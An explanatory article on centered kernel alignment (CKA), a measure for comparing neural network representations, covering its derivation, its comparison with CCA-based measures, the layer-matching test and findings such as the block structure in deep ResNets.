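# Centered kernel alignment (CKA) and Google Brain Toronto's work on comparing neural network representations

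## The problem of comparing what two networks have learned

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similarly two neural networks, or two layers of the same network, encode a set of inputs. The formula already existed in statistics and in kernel learning, a branch of machine learning that works from pairwise comparisons of data points. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) applied it to neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. They wanted to know whether networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights develop similar internal representations, whether a layer in one architecture has a counterpart in another, and how much the answers depend on the training data.

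A network's accuracy reveals little about its internal representations. In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) trained image classifiers with and without label smoothing, a technique that mixes each correct label with an even spread over all the classes. On the CIFAR-10 image collection, the two versions of one network reached 86.7% and 86.8% accuracy. In the last layer before the output, however, label smoothing made the images of each class cluster much more tightly. This difference mattered when the researchers used a trained network as a "teacher", whose outputs serve as training targets for a smaller "student". On handwritten digits, a teacher without label smoothing had 0.67% error and its student had 0.74%. A teacher with label smoothing had a lower error of 0.59%, but its student had a higher error of 0.91%.

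Simon Kornblith, Mohammad Norouzi, Honglak Lee and Geoffrey Hinton wrote the CKA paper, which gives their affiliation only as Google Brain, then Google's deep learning research group, and names Kornblith as corresponding author. Other documents link them to Toronto. Hinton (2017), in *Canada's AI Moment*, announced the launch of Google Brain Toronto on 30 March 2017. The label smoothing paper lists both Kornblith and Hinton at that office, and Norouzi says he moved there from Mountain View in January 2018. Lee's University of Michigan page mentions a past post in the Brain Team but no office, so the Toronto affiliation is secure for only three of the four. Kornblith came to the subject from neuroscience. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists a doctorate in brain and cognitive sciences from MIT, and he joined Google Brain in July 2017. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of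 AI (CTV News, *Toronto's pioneer of artificial intelligence quits Google to openly discuss dangers*).

### A layer as a table of activations

Any comparison of what two networks have learned starts with recording the activation (output number) of each neuron in a layer for each input. For *n* inputs and *p* neurons, this gives a table with *n* rows, one per input, and *p* columns, one per neuron. Researchers call this table the layer's representation of those inputs.

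A toy layer with two neurons might produce the activations (4, 2) for a picture of a cat, (4, 0) for a dog and (1, 1) for a truck. Most methods first center the table of activations by subtracting each column's mean, here 3 and 1, so that every neuron averages zero over the inputs. The rows become (1, 1) for the cat, (1, −1) for the dog and (−2, 0) for the truck. Centering removes each neuron's baseline and keeps the differences between inputs.

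Principal components are directions in a representation, ranked by how much of the variation between inputs lies along them. In the toy layer, the first principal component runs along neuron 1, accounts for three quarters of the variation, and separates the truck from the animals. The second runs along neuron 2 and separates the cat from the dog. In a real layer, a principal component is usually a weighted mix of many neurons.

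Researchers can study a single representation by training a linear probe, a simple classifier such as logistic regression, to see what information can be read from a layer's activations. Kornblith and colleagues trained a probe on each layer of some of their networks to check what CKA indicated. But two layers can support equally accurate probes while arranging the inputs quite differently, so probes alone don't show how similar the layers are.

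Comparing two tables column by column does not work either. If you shuffle the neurons in a layer and reorder the next layer's incoming weights to match, the network computes exactly the same function, so there is no reason to expect neuron 17 in one network to correspond to neuron 17 in another. The two layers may also have different numbers of neurons. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues tried to recover a correspondence, first by matching neurons one-to-one and then with looser one-to-many and many-to-many matchings.

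Even perfectly unshuffling the neurons might not be enough, because useful information is often spread across several neurons. In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) reduced a layer of 512 neurons to 25 well-chosen directions, each a mix of neurons, and the network stayed nearly as accurate. When they tried to capture the best 20 directions with individual neurons, 100 neurons were too few to keep the same accuracy.

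Neuroscientists had faced a harder version of this problem, since nobody can pair the cells of a monkey's brain with the measurement points in a human brain scan. They addressed it with representational similarity analysis. In *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) describe the central step, which is to compute how far apart the response patterns are for every pair of stimuli and collect the distances in a matrix. The size of the matrix depends only on the number of stimuli. *Representational maps in the brain* describes how Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and coworkers used such matrices to compare the inferior temporal cortex, a visual area, in humans and monkeys. The stimuli were pictures of animate and inanimate objects. The human data came from brain scans and the monkey data from single-cell recordings.

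Kornblith and colleagues applied the idea to artificial networks. Their similarity matrix records how similar one network's representations are for every pair of inputs, typically as a dot product (the sum of the products of matching entries in the two rows). In the toy layer, the dot product is 0 for cat and dog, and −2 for either animal with the truck. CKA measures how well two of these matrices agree.

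### Canonical correlation and its variants

Most measures in use before 2019 were based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA), a classical statistical method. CCA finds a weighted sum of the neurons in each of two layers, chosen so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible over the inputs. It then finds the next most correlated pair of sums that is uncorrelated with the first, and continues until the smaller layer has no directions left. This produces a list of correlations between 0 and 1. Researchers usually reduce the list to its mean or the mean of its squares, according to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023).

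A plain mean of the CCA correlations gives every direction equal weight, including those that carry only noise. Raghu and colleagues give the example of comparing a 50-dimensional layer with two 200-dimensional layers that each contain those 50 dimensions. The other 150 dimensions are noise in one layer and useful in the other, but CCA produces the same correlations in both cases. Their remedy, singular vector CCA (SVCCA), keeps only the largest principal components, enough to explain 99% of the variation, and then applies CCA to them. When they tried it on two small networks trained on the same toy task from different starting weights, the most active neurons looked unrelated, but the top SVCCA directions were nearly identical up to a change of sign.

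In *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) introduced projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), which keeps all the directions but weights each correlation in proportion to how much of the layer's original activations its direction accounts for. They had compared layers during training with the same layers at the end, and found that many of the correlations kept changing long after performance had settled. They took the corresponding directions to be noise. In synthetic data with a known shared signal, the unweighted mean of the correlations increasingly underestimated the similarity as the share of noise grew, while PWCCA stayed largely steady and SVCCA fell in between.

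Studies using these tools mostly found limited agreement in the middle of networks. Raghu and colleagues compared two training runs of one convolutional network (the standard design for images at the time) and found that the first and last layers were similar but the middle ones differed. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, searched for groups of neurons in two networks that could reproduce each other's activations, and reported less similarity than people generally expected. Morcos and colleagues found that networks trained on correct labels resembled one another more in their later layers than networks that had memorized random labels did, but the distances among the correctly trained networks were still well above zero.

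Kornblith and colleagues summarize this earlier work as suggesting little similarity between the intermediate layers of separately trained networks. They doubted this conclusion and suspected that the similarity measures were at fault. Opinion has since moved in their direction. *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes a growing, though not unanimous, consensus that good networks tend to learn similar representations.

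### Which differences should count

Every similarity measure ignores some differences between representations. A measure is invariant to a transformation if applying it leaves the score unchanged. "Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" (2019) argues that CCA is invariant to too many transformations.

Few would dispute that a similarity measure should ignore uniform scaling and orthogonal transformations. Uniform scaling multiplies all activations by the same positive number, like a change of units. An orthogonal transformation rotates or reflects the whole representation, which preserves every distance and dot product between inputs. Shuffling the neurons is a special case. Ignoring a stretch of some directions more than others is harder to justify, because such a stretch can change the relative distances between inputs, as in the toy layer.

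| | Original | Rotated a quarter turn | Neuron 2 multiplied by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (1, 5) |
| Dog | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | (1, −5) |
| Truck | (−2, 0) | (0, −2) | (−2, 0) |
| Distance from cat to dog | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Distance from cat to truck | 3.2 | 3.2 | 5.8 |

After the stretch, the cat is closer to the truck than to the dog. CCA still gives the same score, because it can use new weights that cancel the stretch. In general, it is invariant to every invertible linear transformation, meaning any reversible mixture of rotating, stretching and shearing. Any such transformation breaks down into a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation (allowing reflections), so a measure that is invariant to both rotation and the scale of individual neurons is invariant to all such transformations.

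There is a reasonable argument that a similarity measure should ignore invertible linear transformations of a representation. Suppose the next layer computes σ(*XW* + β), where *X* is the representation, *W* the next layer's weights, β a constant shift and σ a fixed nonlinear function. If an invertible matrix *A* transforms *X* into *XA* and the weights change to *A*⁻¹*W*, the output stays the same. Kornblith and colleagues credit this argument to the SVCCA paper. Morcos and colleagues, who include SVCCA's lead author, argue that a measure may as well disregard linear transformations and shifts, because a layer's activations typically go through both before the network uses them again.

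The first objection is Theorem 1 of the 2019 paper, which concerns two representations *X* and *Y* of the same *n* inputs. Each has *p* neurons and rank *n*, so no row is a weighted sum of the others. This requires at least as many neurons as inputs. If a score *s* is invariant to invertible linear transformations of its first argument, then *s*(*X*, *Z*) = *s*(*Y*, *Z*) for any third representation *Z*, whatever *X* and *Y* contain.

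The proof uses the independence of the *n* rows of *X*, which lets one add *p* − *n* further rows to make an invertible square matrix *X*′. *Y* can be extended to *Y*′ in the same way. The matrix *A* = *X*′⁻¹*Y*′ is then invertible and satisfies *X*′*A* = *Y*′, so *XA* = *Y*. By the assumed invariance, *s*(*X*, *Z*) = *s*(*XA*, *Z*) = *s*(*Y*, *Z*).

With enough neurons, a permitted transformation can turn any full-rank representation into any other. Centering lowers the maximum rank to *n* − 1, so the problem already arises with *n* − 1 neurons, as in the toy layer, which has three inputs and two neurons. Multiplying its centered table by the matrix with rows (−0.5, 0.5) and (1.5, 0.5) leaves the cat in place and swaps the dog and the truck. A measure with CCA's invariance therefore cannot distinguish a network that groups the cat with the dog from one that groups it with the truck.

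Layers in real networks can easily have more neurons than there are inputs. A convolutional layer with 96 channels at the full 32-by-32 resolution of a CIFAR-10 image has 98,304 neurons if each position counts separately, and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. Kornblith and colleagues consider it unnatural for a measure to need more examples than were used to train the network. PWCCA has the same problem even though its weights depend on scale, because with enough neurons every correlation equals 1, and so does any weighted average of them. SVCCA can avoid the problem if its first step leaves fewer directions than there are inputs.

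The second objection is that training depends on scale. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the error. In a linear model, it makes the fastest progress along the largest principal components of the input. If training stops early, or the model has more parameters than the data can determine, the solution depends on how the input was stretched. Rotating the input has no such effect when the random starting weights are equally likely to point in any direction. Kornblith and colleagues also cite similar results for infinitely wide networks and the popularity of batch normalization, a technique that rescales activations during training. The popularity of batch normalization is weaker evidence, since a technique can be popular for many reasons.

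They also found that, on the CIFAR-10 test images, two networks trained from different starting weights had similar first and second principal components at the same intermediate layer. Distances between inputs depend mainly on the largest components, so the distances were similar across networks too. CCA makes no use of this agreement and gives the same score to two networks that match only in their largest components as to two that match only in their smallest.

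The two sides are partly answering different questions. The next-layer argument concerns what a later layer could extract if its weights were free to adapt, in which case stretching the activations is harmless. Stretching also makes no difference to a linear probe trained without a penalty on large weights, for the same reason. In a finished network, however, the next layer's weights are fixed, so stretching the activations changes the output. The argument from training concerns how networks acquire their representations, and its clearest form covers only linear models. Theorem 1 applies to either question, but only when there are few inputs relative to the number of neurons.

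Kornblith and colleagues call measuring similarity an ill-defined problem, because it is not entirely clear which aspects of a representation a measure should capture. So in addition to arguing from invariance, they tested whether each measure could match a layer to its counterpart in a retrained copy of the same network.

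## How CKA is computed and how it was tested

CKA takes two tables of activations for the same *n* inputs and produces a number between 0 and 1. The tables can have different numbers of columns, but the rows must list the inputs in the same order. Suppose two layers with two neurons each produce these activations for four inputs:

| Input | *X* | *Y* |
|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | (1, 1) |
| b | (2, −1) | (1, −1) |
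| c | (−2, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| d | (−2, −1) | (−1, −1) |

*Y* is *X* with the first neuron's activations halved. The first step is to center both tables, which changes nothing here because every column already averages zero.

The second step is to form each layer's similarity matrix by taking the dot product of every pair of rows. In matrix notation these are *XX*ᵀ and *YY*ᵀ, where ᵀ swaps rows and columns. Each matrix has 16 entries but only a few distinct values:

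| Entries (four of each kind) | In *XX*ᵀ | In *YY*ᵀ |
|---|---|---|
| An input with itself | 5 | 2 |
| a with b, c with d | 3 | 0 |
| a with c, b with d | −3 | 0 |
| a with d, b with c | −5 | −2 |

The third step is to multiply the matching entries of the two matrices and add up the products. This gives 4 × (10 + 0 + 0 + 10) = 80. Dividing by (*n* − 1)², which is 9 here, gives the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), about 8.9. Gretton and coworkers proposed HSIC in 2005 to test whether two sets of variables are independent.

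HSIC depends on the units of measurement. Doubling every activation in *X* would quadruple it, although the inputs would keep the same arrangement. The last step therefore divides the HSIC of the two layers by the geometric mean of each layer's HSIC with itself:

CKA = HSIC(*K*, *L*) / √(HSIC(*K*, *K*) · HSIC(*L*, *L*))

Here *K* and *L* are the two similarity matrices. The factor (*n* − 1)² cancels, so CKA can be computed from the sums alone. The squared entries of *XX*ᵀ add up to 272 and those of *YY*ᵀ to 32, so CKA = 80/√(272 · 32) ≈ 0.86. If you write each centered matrix as one long vector, CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

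The halving doesn't affect CCA, which gives these two layers a score of 1. CKA would also be 1 if *Y* were a pure rotation of *X*.

Normalizing discards the overall size of the activations, which some researchers would rather keep. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) uses the same products of entries to calculate a distance between the two centered matrices without dividing out their size.

### Comparing inputs by comparing neurons

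Similarity matrices grow with the square of the number of inputs. For the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, each would have 100 million entries. When the measure of likeness is a plain dot product, a shortcut avoids building them:

linear CKA = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ · ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

The bars denote the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. *Y*ᵀ*X* has one entry for each pairing of a neuron in *Y* with a neuron in *X*, which is the dot product of their columns. Two layers of 64 neurons each give 4,096 entries, regardless of the number of inputs.

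The shortcut works because both methods add up the same terms in a different order. Each entry of *XX*ᵀ is a sum over the neurons of *X*, and each entry of *YY*ᵀ is a sum over the neurons of *Y*, so the total from the third step is a sum of the terms *x*ᵢₖ *x*ⱼₖ *y*ᵢₗ *y*ⱼₗ over all pairs of inputs *i*, *j* and all pairs of neurons *k*, *l*. For a fixed pair of neurons, adding over the inputs gives (Σᵢ *x*ᵢₖ *y*ᵢₗ)², the squared dot product of neuron *k*'s column with neuron *l*'s. In the example, the entries of *Y*ᵀ*X* are 8, 0, 0 and 4, and their squares add up to 64 + 16 = 80, as before.

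Google's *Demo code for "Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited"* (2019) runs both versions on random data with 100 inputs and 10 neurons per layer and gets 0.55761 from each. The version based on neurons is faster when there are more inputs than neurons.

For centered data, these dot products are covariances up to a constant. Linear CKA therefore uses every pairing of a neuron in one layer with a neuron in the other, so there is no need to decide which neurons correspond. It equals 0 only if every neuron in one layer is uncorrelated with every neuron in the other. With a single neuron in each layer, it is the square of the correlation coefficient, so a correlation of 0.7 gives a score of 0.49.

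### Where the formula came from

Statisticians had been using linear CKA for decades as the RV coefficient, which Escoufier introduced in the early 1970s. *A Unifying Tool for Linear Multivariate Statistical Methods* (Robert and Escoufier, 1976) treats it as a measure of similarity between two configurations of points that represent the same sample. According to *Tests of independence and Beyond* (Josse and Holmes, 2013), it is a standard tool in fields such as food science, where researchers compare sensory descriptions of products like wine with their chemical measurements.

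Researchers working on kernels arrived at the same formula separately. A kernel is a function that gives the similarity of two data points, and many learning algorithms need the user to choose one. In *On Kernel-Target Alignment*, Cristianini, Elisseeff and colleagues (2002) proposed a way to judge how well a kernel suits a classification task before training. They compared the kernel's similarity matrix with an ideal one, in which two points have similarity 1 if their labels match and −1 if they differ. Their score was the cosine described above, without centering.

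Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh added the centering and showed why it matters in *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* (2012). In their example, a fraction α of the points lie at (−1, 0) with label −1, the rest lie at (1, 0) with label +1, and the kernel is the dot product plus 1. The classes are easy to separate, but the uncentered score is √(α² + (1 − α)²), which falls to 0.71 when the classes are the same size. The centered score is 1 for any mixture of the two. On Splice, a real dataset, the correlation between a kernel's score and its accuracy was 0.95 with centering and −0.45 without.

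Neurons with a large baseline would cause a similar problem in a network. Adding a third neuron that always outputs 10 to both *X* and *Y* raises the uncentered score from 0.86 to more than 0.999. Two layers with a CKA of 0 would score almost as high, because the constant neuron adds 100 to every entry of both similarity matrices.

Josse and Holmes remark that the kernel literature seems to have overlooked the RV coefficient. Kornblith and colleagues cite both the kernel work and the RV work, and note that CKA with a linear kernel is the same as the RV coefficient.

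### Weighting by variance

They also rewrote the formula in terms of principal components, which makes the difference from CCA explicit. Let *u*ᵢ be the list of the inputs' positions along the *i*-th principal component of *X*, scaled to length 1, and let λᵢ be the sum of the squared positions before scaling. λᵢ is then proportional to the variance along that component. Let *v*ⱼ and μⱼ be the same quantities for *Y*. The dot product ⟨*u*ᵢ, *v*ⱼ⟩ is the correlation between component *i* of one layer and component *j* of the other. If *p* is the number of neurons in the smaller layer, and no neuron is a weighted sum of the others, the mean squared CCA correlation is

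CCA = Σᵢ Σⱼ ⟨*u*ᵢ, *v*ⱼ⟩² / *p*

while Equation 14 of the 2019 paper gives

linear CKA = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ μⱼ ⟨*u*ᵢ, *v*ⱼ⟩² / (√(Σᵢ λᵢ²) · √(Σⱼ μⱼ²))

Both formulas add up the same squared correlations. CCA counts them equally, whereas CKA multiplies each one by the variances of its two components. In the four-input example, the λ values are 16 and 4, and the μ values are both 4. Matching components correlate perfectly, and all other pairs have zero correlation. CCA is therefore (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and the numerator of CKA is 16 · 4 + 4 · 4 = 80.

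The weighting has a large effect even in this small example. CKA would be 0.97 if *Y* contained only the first neuron of *X* and 0.24 if it contained only the second, while CCA would be 1 in both cases.

Linear regression lies between the two. It predicts every neuron in *X* from the neurons in *Y*, and the similarity score is the fraction of variance explained. That fraction weights each squared correlation by λᵢ but not by μⱼ, so it takes account of scale only in the layer being predicted. Kornblith and colleagues proved that squaring the correlations and the dot products in the formula for PWCCA turns it into linear regression.

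### Linear and RBF kernels

The four steps can use measures of similarity other than the dot product. The main alternative is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(−*d*²/2σ²), where *d* is the distance between the two inputs' representations. It gives a similarity near 1 to close neighbors and near 0 to distant inputs, and the bandwidth σ determines what counts as close. With this kernel, one centers the similarity matrix itself by subtracting its row and column means and adding back the overall mean.

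An RBF kernel can detect relationships that a linear one misses. Suppose a third layer has one neuron, which outputs 1 for inputs a and d and −1 for b and c. *X* fully determines this output, which is positive exactly when the two neurons of *X* have the same sign. But the output is uncorrelated with each of those neurons, so linear CKA is 0. RBF CKA is about 0.33 if σ is 0.4 times the median distance between inputs, and about 0.06 if σ equals the median distance.

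The drop toward 0 follows the general rule that RBF CKA approaches linear CKA as the bandwidth σ grows, with a gap that shrinks roughly as 1/σ². Alvarez (2026), in *Data eccentricity, asymptotics of Gaussian RBF reproducing kernel Hilbert space*, restates this result and relates the bandwidth needed for the two to agree to the ratio between the largest and the median distance in the data. A few extreme outliers can therefore make the two versions differ at bandwidths where they would otherwise agree.

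Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance, so that scaling all activations by the same factor doesn't change the score. They found that the linear and RBF kernels gave similar results in most experiments, and used the linear one unless they said otherwise. *Knowledge distillation through geometry-aware representational alignment* (2025) describes CKA as almost always linear in practice. The linear version has no bandwidth to choose and allows the shortcut through neurons. Scores from different kernels are not interchangeable, though. On the random data in Google's demo, linear CKA was 0.56 and RBF CKA, with σ at half the median distance, was 0.65.

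### The layer-matching test

To compare the measures, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. The network had ten layers and reached 89.4% accuracy on average. They excluded the output layer, leaving nine. For each layer in one copy, they used each measure to find the most similar layer in another copy, and counted the match as correct if it was at the same position. Guessing would be correct one time in nine, or 11.1%.

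They repeated the test on ten Transformers (the architecture behind most language models) trained to translate English into German. They used only the encoder, the part that reads the English sentence. Its 12 sublayers alternate between self-attention, which combines information from different words, and a feed-forward network, which processes each word separately. They recorded activations at four points in each sublayer: after a normalization step, after a learned rescaling of each neuron, after the attention or feed-forward operation, and after adding the result to the sublayer's input. The table gives the percentage of correct matches.

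| Measure | Image network | Transformer: normalization | Rescaling | Attention or feed-forward | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 78.6 | 95.6 | 86.0 | 73.6 |
| RBF CKA (σ = 0.4 × median) | 99.1 | 92.3 | 96.5 | 89.1 | 98.1 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 78.1 | 83.7 | 76.0 | 36.9 |
| Linear HSIC | 22.2 | – | – | – | – |
| SVCCA (mean square) | 15.1 | 85.4 | 86.9 | 90.8 | 84.7 |
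| PWCCA | 11.1 | 88.5 | 88.9 | 96.1 | 87.0 |
| CCA (mean square) | 10.6 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 95.3 | 95.2 |
| Guessing | 11.1 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 |

On the image networks, linear CKA almost always identified the right layer, while PWCCA did no better than guessing. The plain mean of the CCA correlations was right only 1.4% of the time, far worse than guessing, so it must have been biased toward particular wrong layers. Kornblith and colleagues tried SVCCA with other cutoffs for discarding small components, but none revealed the layer structure. RBF CKA's accuracy dropped to 80.6% when the bandwidth was narrowed to 0.2 times the median distance.

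Theorem 1, the proof that CCA breaks down when there are at least as many neurons as inputs, does not explain these failures on its own, because the researchers used the 50,000 training images and even the widest layers have only 16,384 neurons, counting each image position separately. Ignoring scale seems to be a large part of the problem, since linear regression, which takes account of scale in one of the two representations, did much better than CCA. But PWCCA also uses scale in one representation and gained almost nothing from it. Normalization matters a great deal too, since linear HSIC, the numerator of linear CKA, scored only 22.2%. Without normalization, a layer with large activations can seem similar to everything.

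The Transformer results were much less one-sided. Every measure scored well above chance, and linear CKA was behind PWCCA at three of the four points. RBF CKA with a bandwidth of 0.4 times the median distance had the highest accuracy at three points, and PWCCA had the highest at the other. One possible reason CCA did better here is that the Transformer's layers all have the same width, while the image network's range from 64 to 16,384 neurons.

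CCA is invariant to the learned rescaling, so its accuracy was 87.8% both before and after this step. Linear CKA's accuracy rose from 78.6% to 95.6%. After the rescaling, CKA also showed that attention sublayers resembled other attention sublayers more than feed-forward ones, a pattern that the other measures did not show.

Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, reran the test on newer image classifiers, again with ten copies trained on CIFAR-10. For ResNet-18, a convolutional network with shortcut connections between layers, linear CKA found the right layer 96.1% of the time, PWCCA 12.5%, and Procrustes distance 19.2%. Procrustes distance is the mismatch left after rotating one representation to fit the other as well as possible. The formula they give for it does not remove differences in overall scale, which may have hurt its accuracy in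 the same way as HSIC's. Another measure also did well, at 92.5%. It fits a linear map plus a constant shift from one layer to the other and uses the remaining error as a distance.

For a small vision Transformer, linear CKA's accuracy fell to 34.8%, which was still the highest of the six methods. PWCCA scored 8.3%, the same as guessing among 12 layers.

### What counts as the right answer

The layer-matching test assumes that a layer's true counterpart is the one at the same position. Kornblith and colleagues present this as an intuition about what similarity should mean. It is reasonable for a network whose layers do clearly different things, but nobody has an independent way to check it. If several neighboring layers have nearly the same representation, even a good measure could easily pick the wrong one. The test therefore can't show whether the 34.8% for the vision Transformer reflects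 a weakness in CKA or a real resemblance between layers.

Using the test to support a claim that separately trained networks learn similar things is also somewhat circular, since the test assumes that their layers correspond. The assumption is weaker than the claim, though, because it only requires the matching layer to be more similar than the others, however similar that is. A measure could therefore pass with scores of 0.11 for the right layer and 0.10 for all the rest. High accuracy supports the way CKA ranks layers, but it does not establish that 0.9 means "very similar" or that a difference between 0.6 and 0.7 is important.

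Balogh and Jelasity added a version of the test that compares layers within a single network, where each layer should indisputably be most similar to itself. Linear CKA, PWCCA and Procrustes distance all scored 100%, so this version is too easy to show any difference between them. A popular alternative connects the first part of one network to the last part of another through a small trained layer and measures the accuracy of the combined network. In ResNet-18, that method identified a layer as most similar to itself only 63.8% of the time.

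Researchers still use the original test to evaluate new measures. *Beyond Activation Alignment* (2026) includes linear and RBF CKA as baselines and adds a more gradual criterion, which tracks how similarity declines as the layers get further apart, so a measure that narrowly misses the matching layer gets some credit.

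## What CKA has been used to find out

### Depth, width and training data

Kornblith and colleagues also used CKA to study how a network's depth, width and training data affect its representations. For depth, they repeated the layers of a small convolutional network two, four or eight times. Doubling the depth improved accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the deeper versions did worse. In the deepest version, more than half of the network had representations very similar to the last layer's.

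A high CKA score could hide small differences that matter for classification, so the researchers also trained a linear probe on each layer. In the shallower networks, the probes became more accurate from layer to layer. In the deepest one, they stopped improving less than halfway through, which agrees with the CKA results. Test accuracy shows that the deepest network is worse, but not where its layers stop being useful. The probes alone would have been enough to find that point, so CKA's main advantage here is that it needs no labels or extra training.

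A 62-layer ResNet did not have this problem. Its scores formed a grid because the activations just after each shortcut connection resembled one another, but the activations in between did not. The researchers also compared networks of different depths. Judging by the scores, making a network deeper in effect inserts new layers between the old ones.

Separately trained copies of a network learned more similar representations as the number of channels per layer increased, with CKA between them approaching 1. Early layers reached high similarity at smaller widths than later layers did. Morcos and colleagues had already reported the general trend using CCA.

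To study the effect of training data, Kornblith and colleagues compared ten networks trained on CIFAR-10 with ten trained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 different classes. The two groups had similar representations in their early layers but not in their later ones. Similarity to untrained networks was much lower, so the shared architecture alone can't explain the resemblance. Comparing outputs could not have shown this resemblance, because the two groups sort images into different classes.

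The researchers also found that the large principal components shared by copies of a network trained on CIFAR-10 made up only a small part of each layer. In the 64-neuron layer just before the output, two copies shared about ten directions, the same as the number of classes.

### The block structure

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, applied CKA to ResNets with up to 224 layers or up to ten times the usual width. For each network, they drew a heatmap of the CKA scores between every pair of layers. The heatmaps of small networks showed a checkerboard pattern. Those of large networks contained a large square of uniformly high scores, usually in the later layers, which the researchers named the block structure. It appeared in every training run, though its size and position varied.

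Whether blocks appear depends on a network's size relative to its training data. When the researchers trained the same architectures on a fraction of CIFAR-10, blocks appeared in narrower and shallower networks that had none when trained on the full dataset.

The blocks arose because the layers inside each one had nearly the same first principal component, which accounted for most of the variation in each layer. Linear CKA weights components by variance, so a single large one can determine the score. Suppose the first component accounts for 90% of the variation in each of two layers, and ten others account for 1% each. If the first components match perfectly and the others have nothing in common, CKA is still 0.999. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the first component from the real representations, the blocks nearly disappeared.

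Two other tests suggested that many layers in a block are redundant. The accuracy of linear probes improved little from one end of a block to the other. The researchers also deleted groups of layers while keeping the shortcut connections. Accuracy barely changed when the deleted layers came from the middle stage of a network with a block, but similar deletions reduced accuracy more in networks without blocks.

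Layers inside the blocks also looked very different from one training run to the next, although the networks were about equally accurate. Layers outside the blocks resembled those at the same relative depth in other networks, even networks of a different width or depth. The differences inside the blocks limit the earlier finding that wider networks grow more alike. They also raised the question of whether the dominant component reflected something real in the images or was an accident of training.

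In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) examined where each test image fell along the dominant component of a network's representations. Most images had small values, but a few had values orders of magnitude larger than the median. Within each network, these few images looked alike. In one 164-layer ResNet they all had blue backgrounds, while in a copy trained from different starting weights they had white ones. In networks trained on microscope images of tissue, they had a clear pink background or large dark spots.

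The researchers then removed the dominant inputs from the images used to calculate CKA, leaving the networks unchanged. Removing the top 10% erased the blocks in all three training runs they examined, and in one run removing 1% was enough. Blocks also disappeared when they used other kernels, although the linear kernel had initially produced the strongest blocks.

A further experiment tested whether background color was responsible. The researchers filled whole images with the color of a dominant image's top left pixel. In the network with blue dominant inputs, solid blue images produced even larger activations than the originals, and solid white ones produced much smaller ones. The reverse happened in the network with white dominant inputs.

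The block structure therefore reflects a real property of these networks, which react very strongly to a simple feature of certain images and carry that reaction through many layers. The evidence of redundancy is also still valid, because it comes from probes and deletions. But the heatmaps were misleading about how the layers represent ordinary images. A score near 1 mostly reflected a few images with huge activations, so it did not show that the layers represented all the images in nearly the same way. Similarly, the low scores between training runs may arise because one network reacts to blue backgrounds and another to white, and they do not show that the two networks differ in other ways.

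Networks do not need blocks to perform well. Nguyen and colleagues added a penalty during training whenever the first component accounted for more than 20% of a layer's variation. This eliminated the blocks and left accuracy the same or slightly higher. Accuracy went from 94.4% to 94.5% for a 164-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, and from 74.0% to 75.2% for a 224-layer one on CIFAR-100. Randomly altering the colors of the training images also weakened the blocks. The researchers caution that such changes to training can affect accuracy in other ways, so the gains don't prove that blocks are harmful.

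### Other work by the Toronto researchers

Hinton, Kornblith and their coworkers also studied representations by measuring how the classes are arranged in a layer. The label smoothing study, for example, found tighter clusters and worse teachers. In 2019 Nicholas Frosst, Nicolas Papernot and Hinton published *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*. Their measure compares how close inputs are to others of the same class with how close they are to inputs of different classes. They found that encouraging the classes to mix in the hidden layers slightly improved accuracy on new data and made the networks' confidence on unfamiliar inputs more reliable.

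Kornblith, Ting Chen, Lee and Norouzi used CKA in their 2021 paper *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* to compare networks trained with different loss functions, the measures of error that training reduces. Several alternatives to the standard loss gave higher accuracy on ImageNet, a large image collection, but produced features that were less useful for other tasks. Using CKA, they found that the choice of loss function changed only the last few layers. To look for the cause of the trade-off, they then examined the layer before the output and found that the losses that gave higher accuracy also separated the classes more strongly.

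### Comparing vision models

Vision transformers cut an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes words. By 2021 they rivaled convolutional networks in accuracy, but it was unclear whether they solved the task in the same way. Maithra Raghu, Thomas Unterthiner, Kornblith and coworkers used CKA to compare the two in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* A ResNet's early and late layers had clearly different representations, while a vision transformer's representations were much more uniform across its layers, probably because self-attention lets even the first layers combine information from the whole image. This uniformity may help explain why the layers of retrained vision transformers were hard to match using CKA.

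In a later comparison of many more models, *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues (2025) calculated linear CKA between every pair of 64 vision models on 23 image datasets to find out whether models that look similar on one dataset also look similar on another. For each pair of datasets, they correlated the two lists of scores, so the result depends on which pairs of models are more alike, not on how high the scores are overall.

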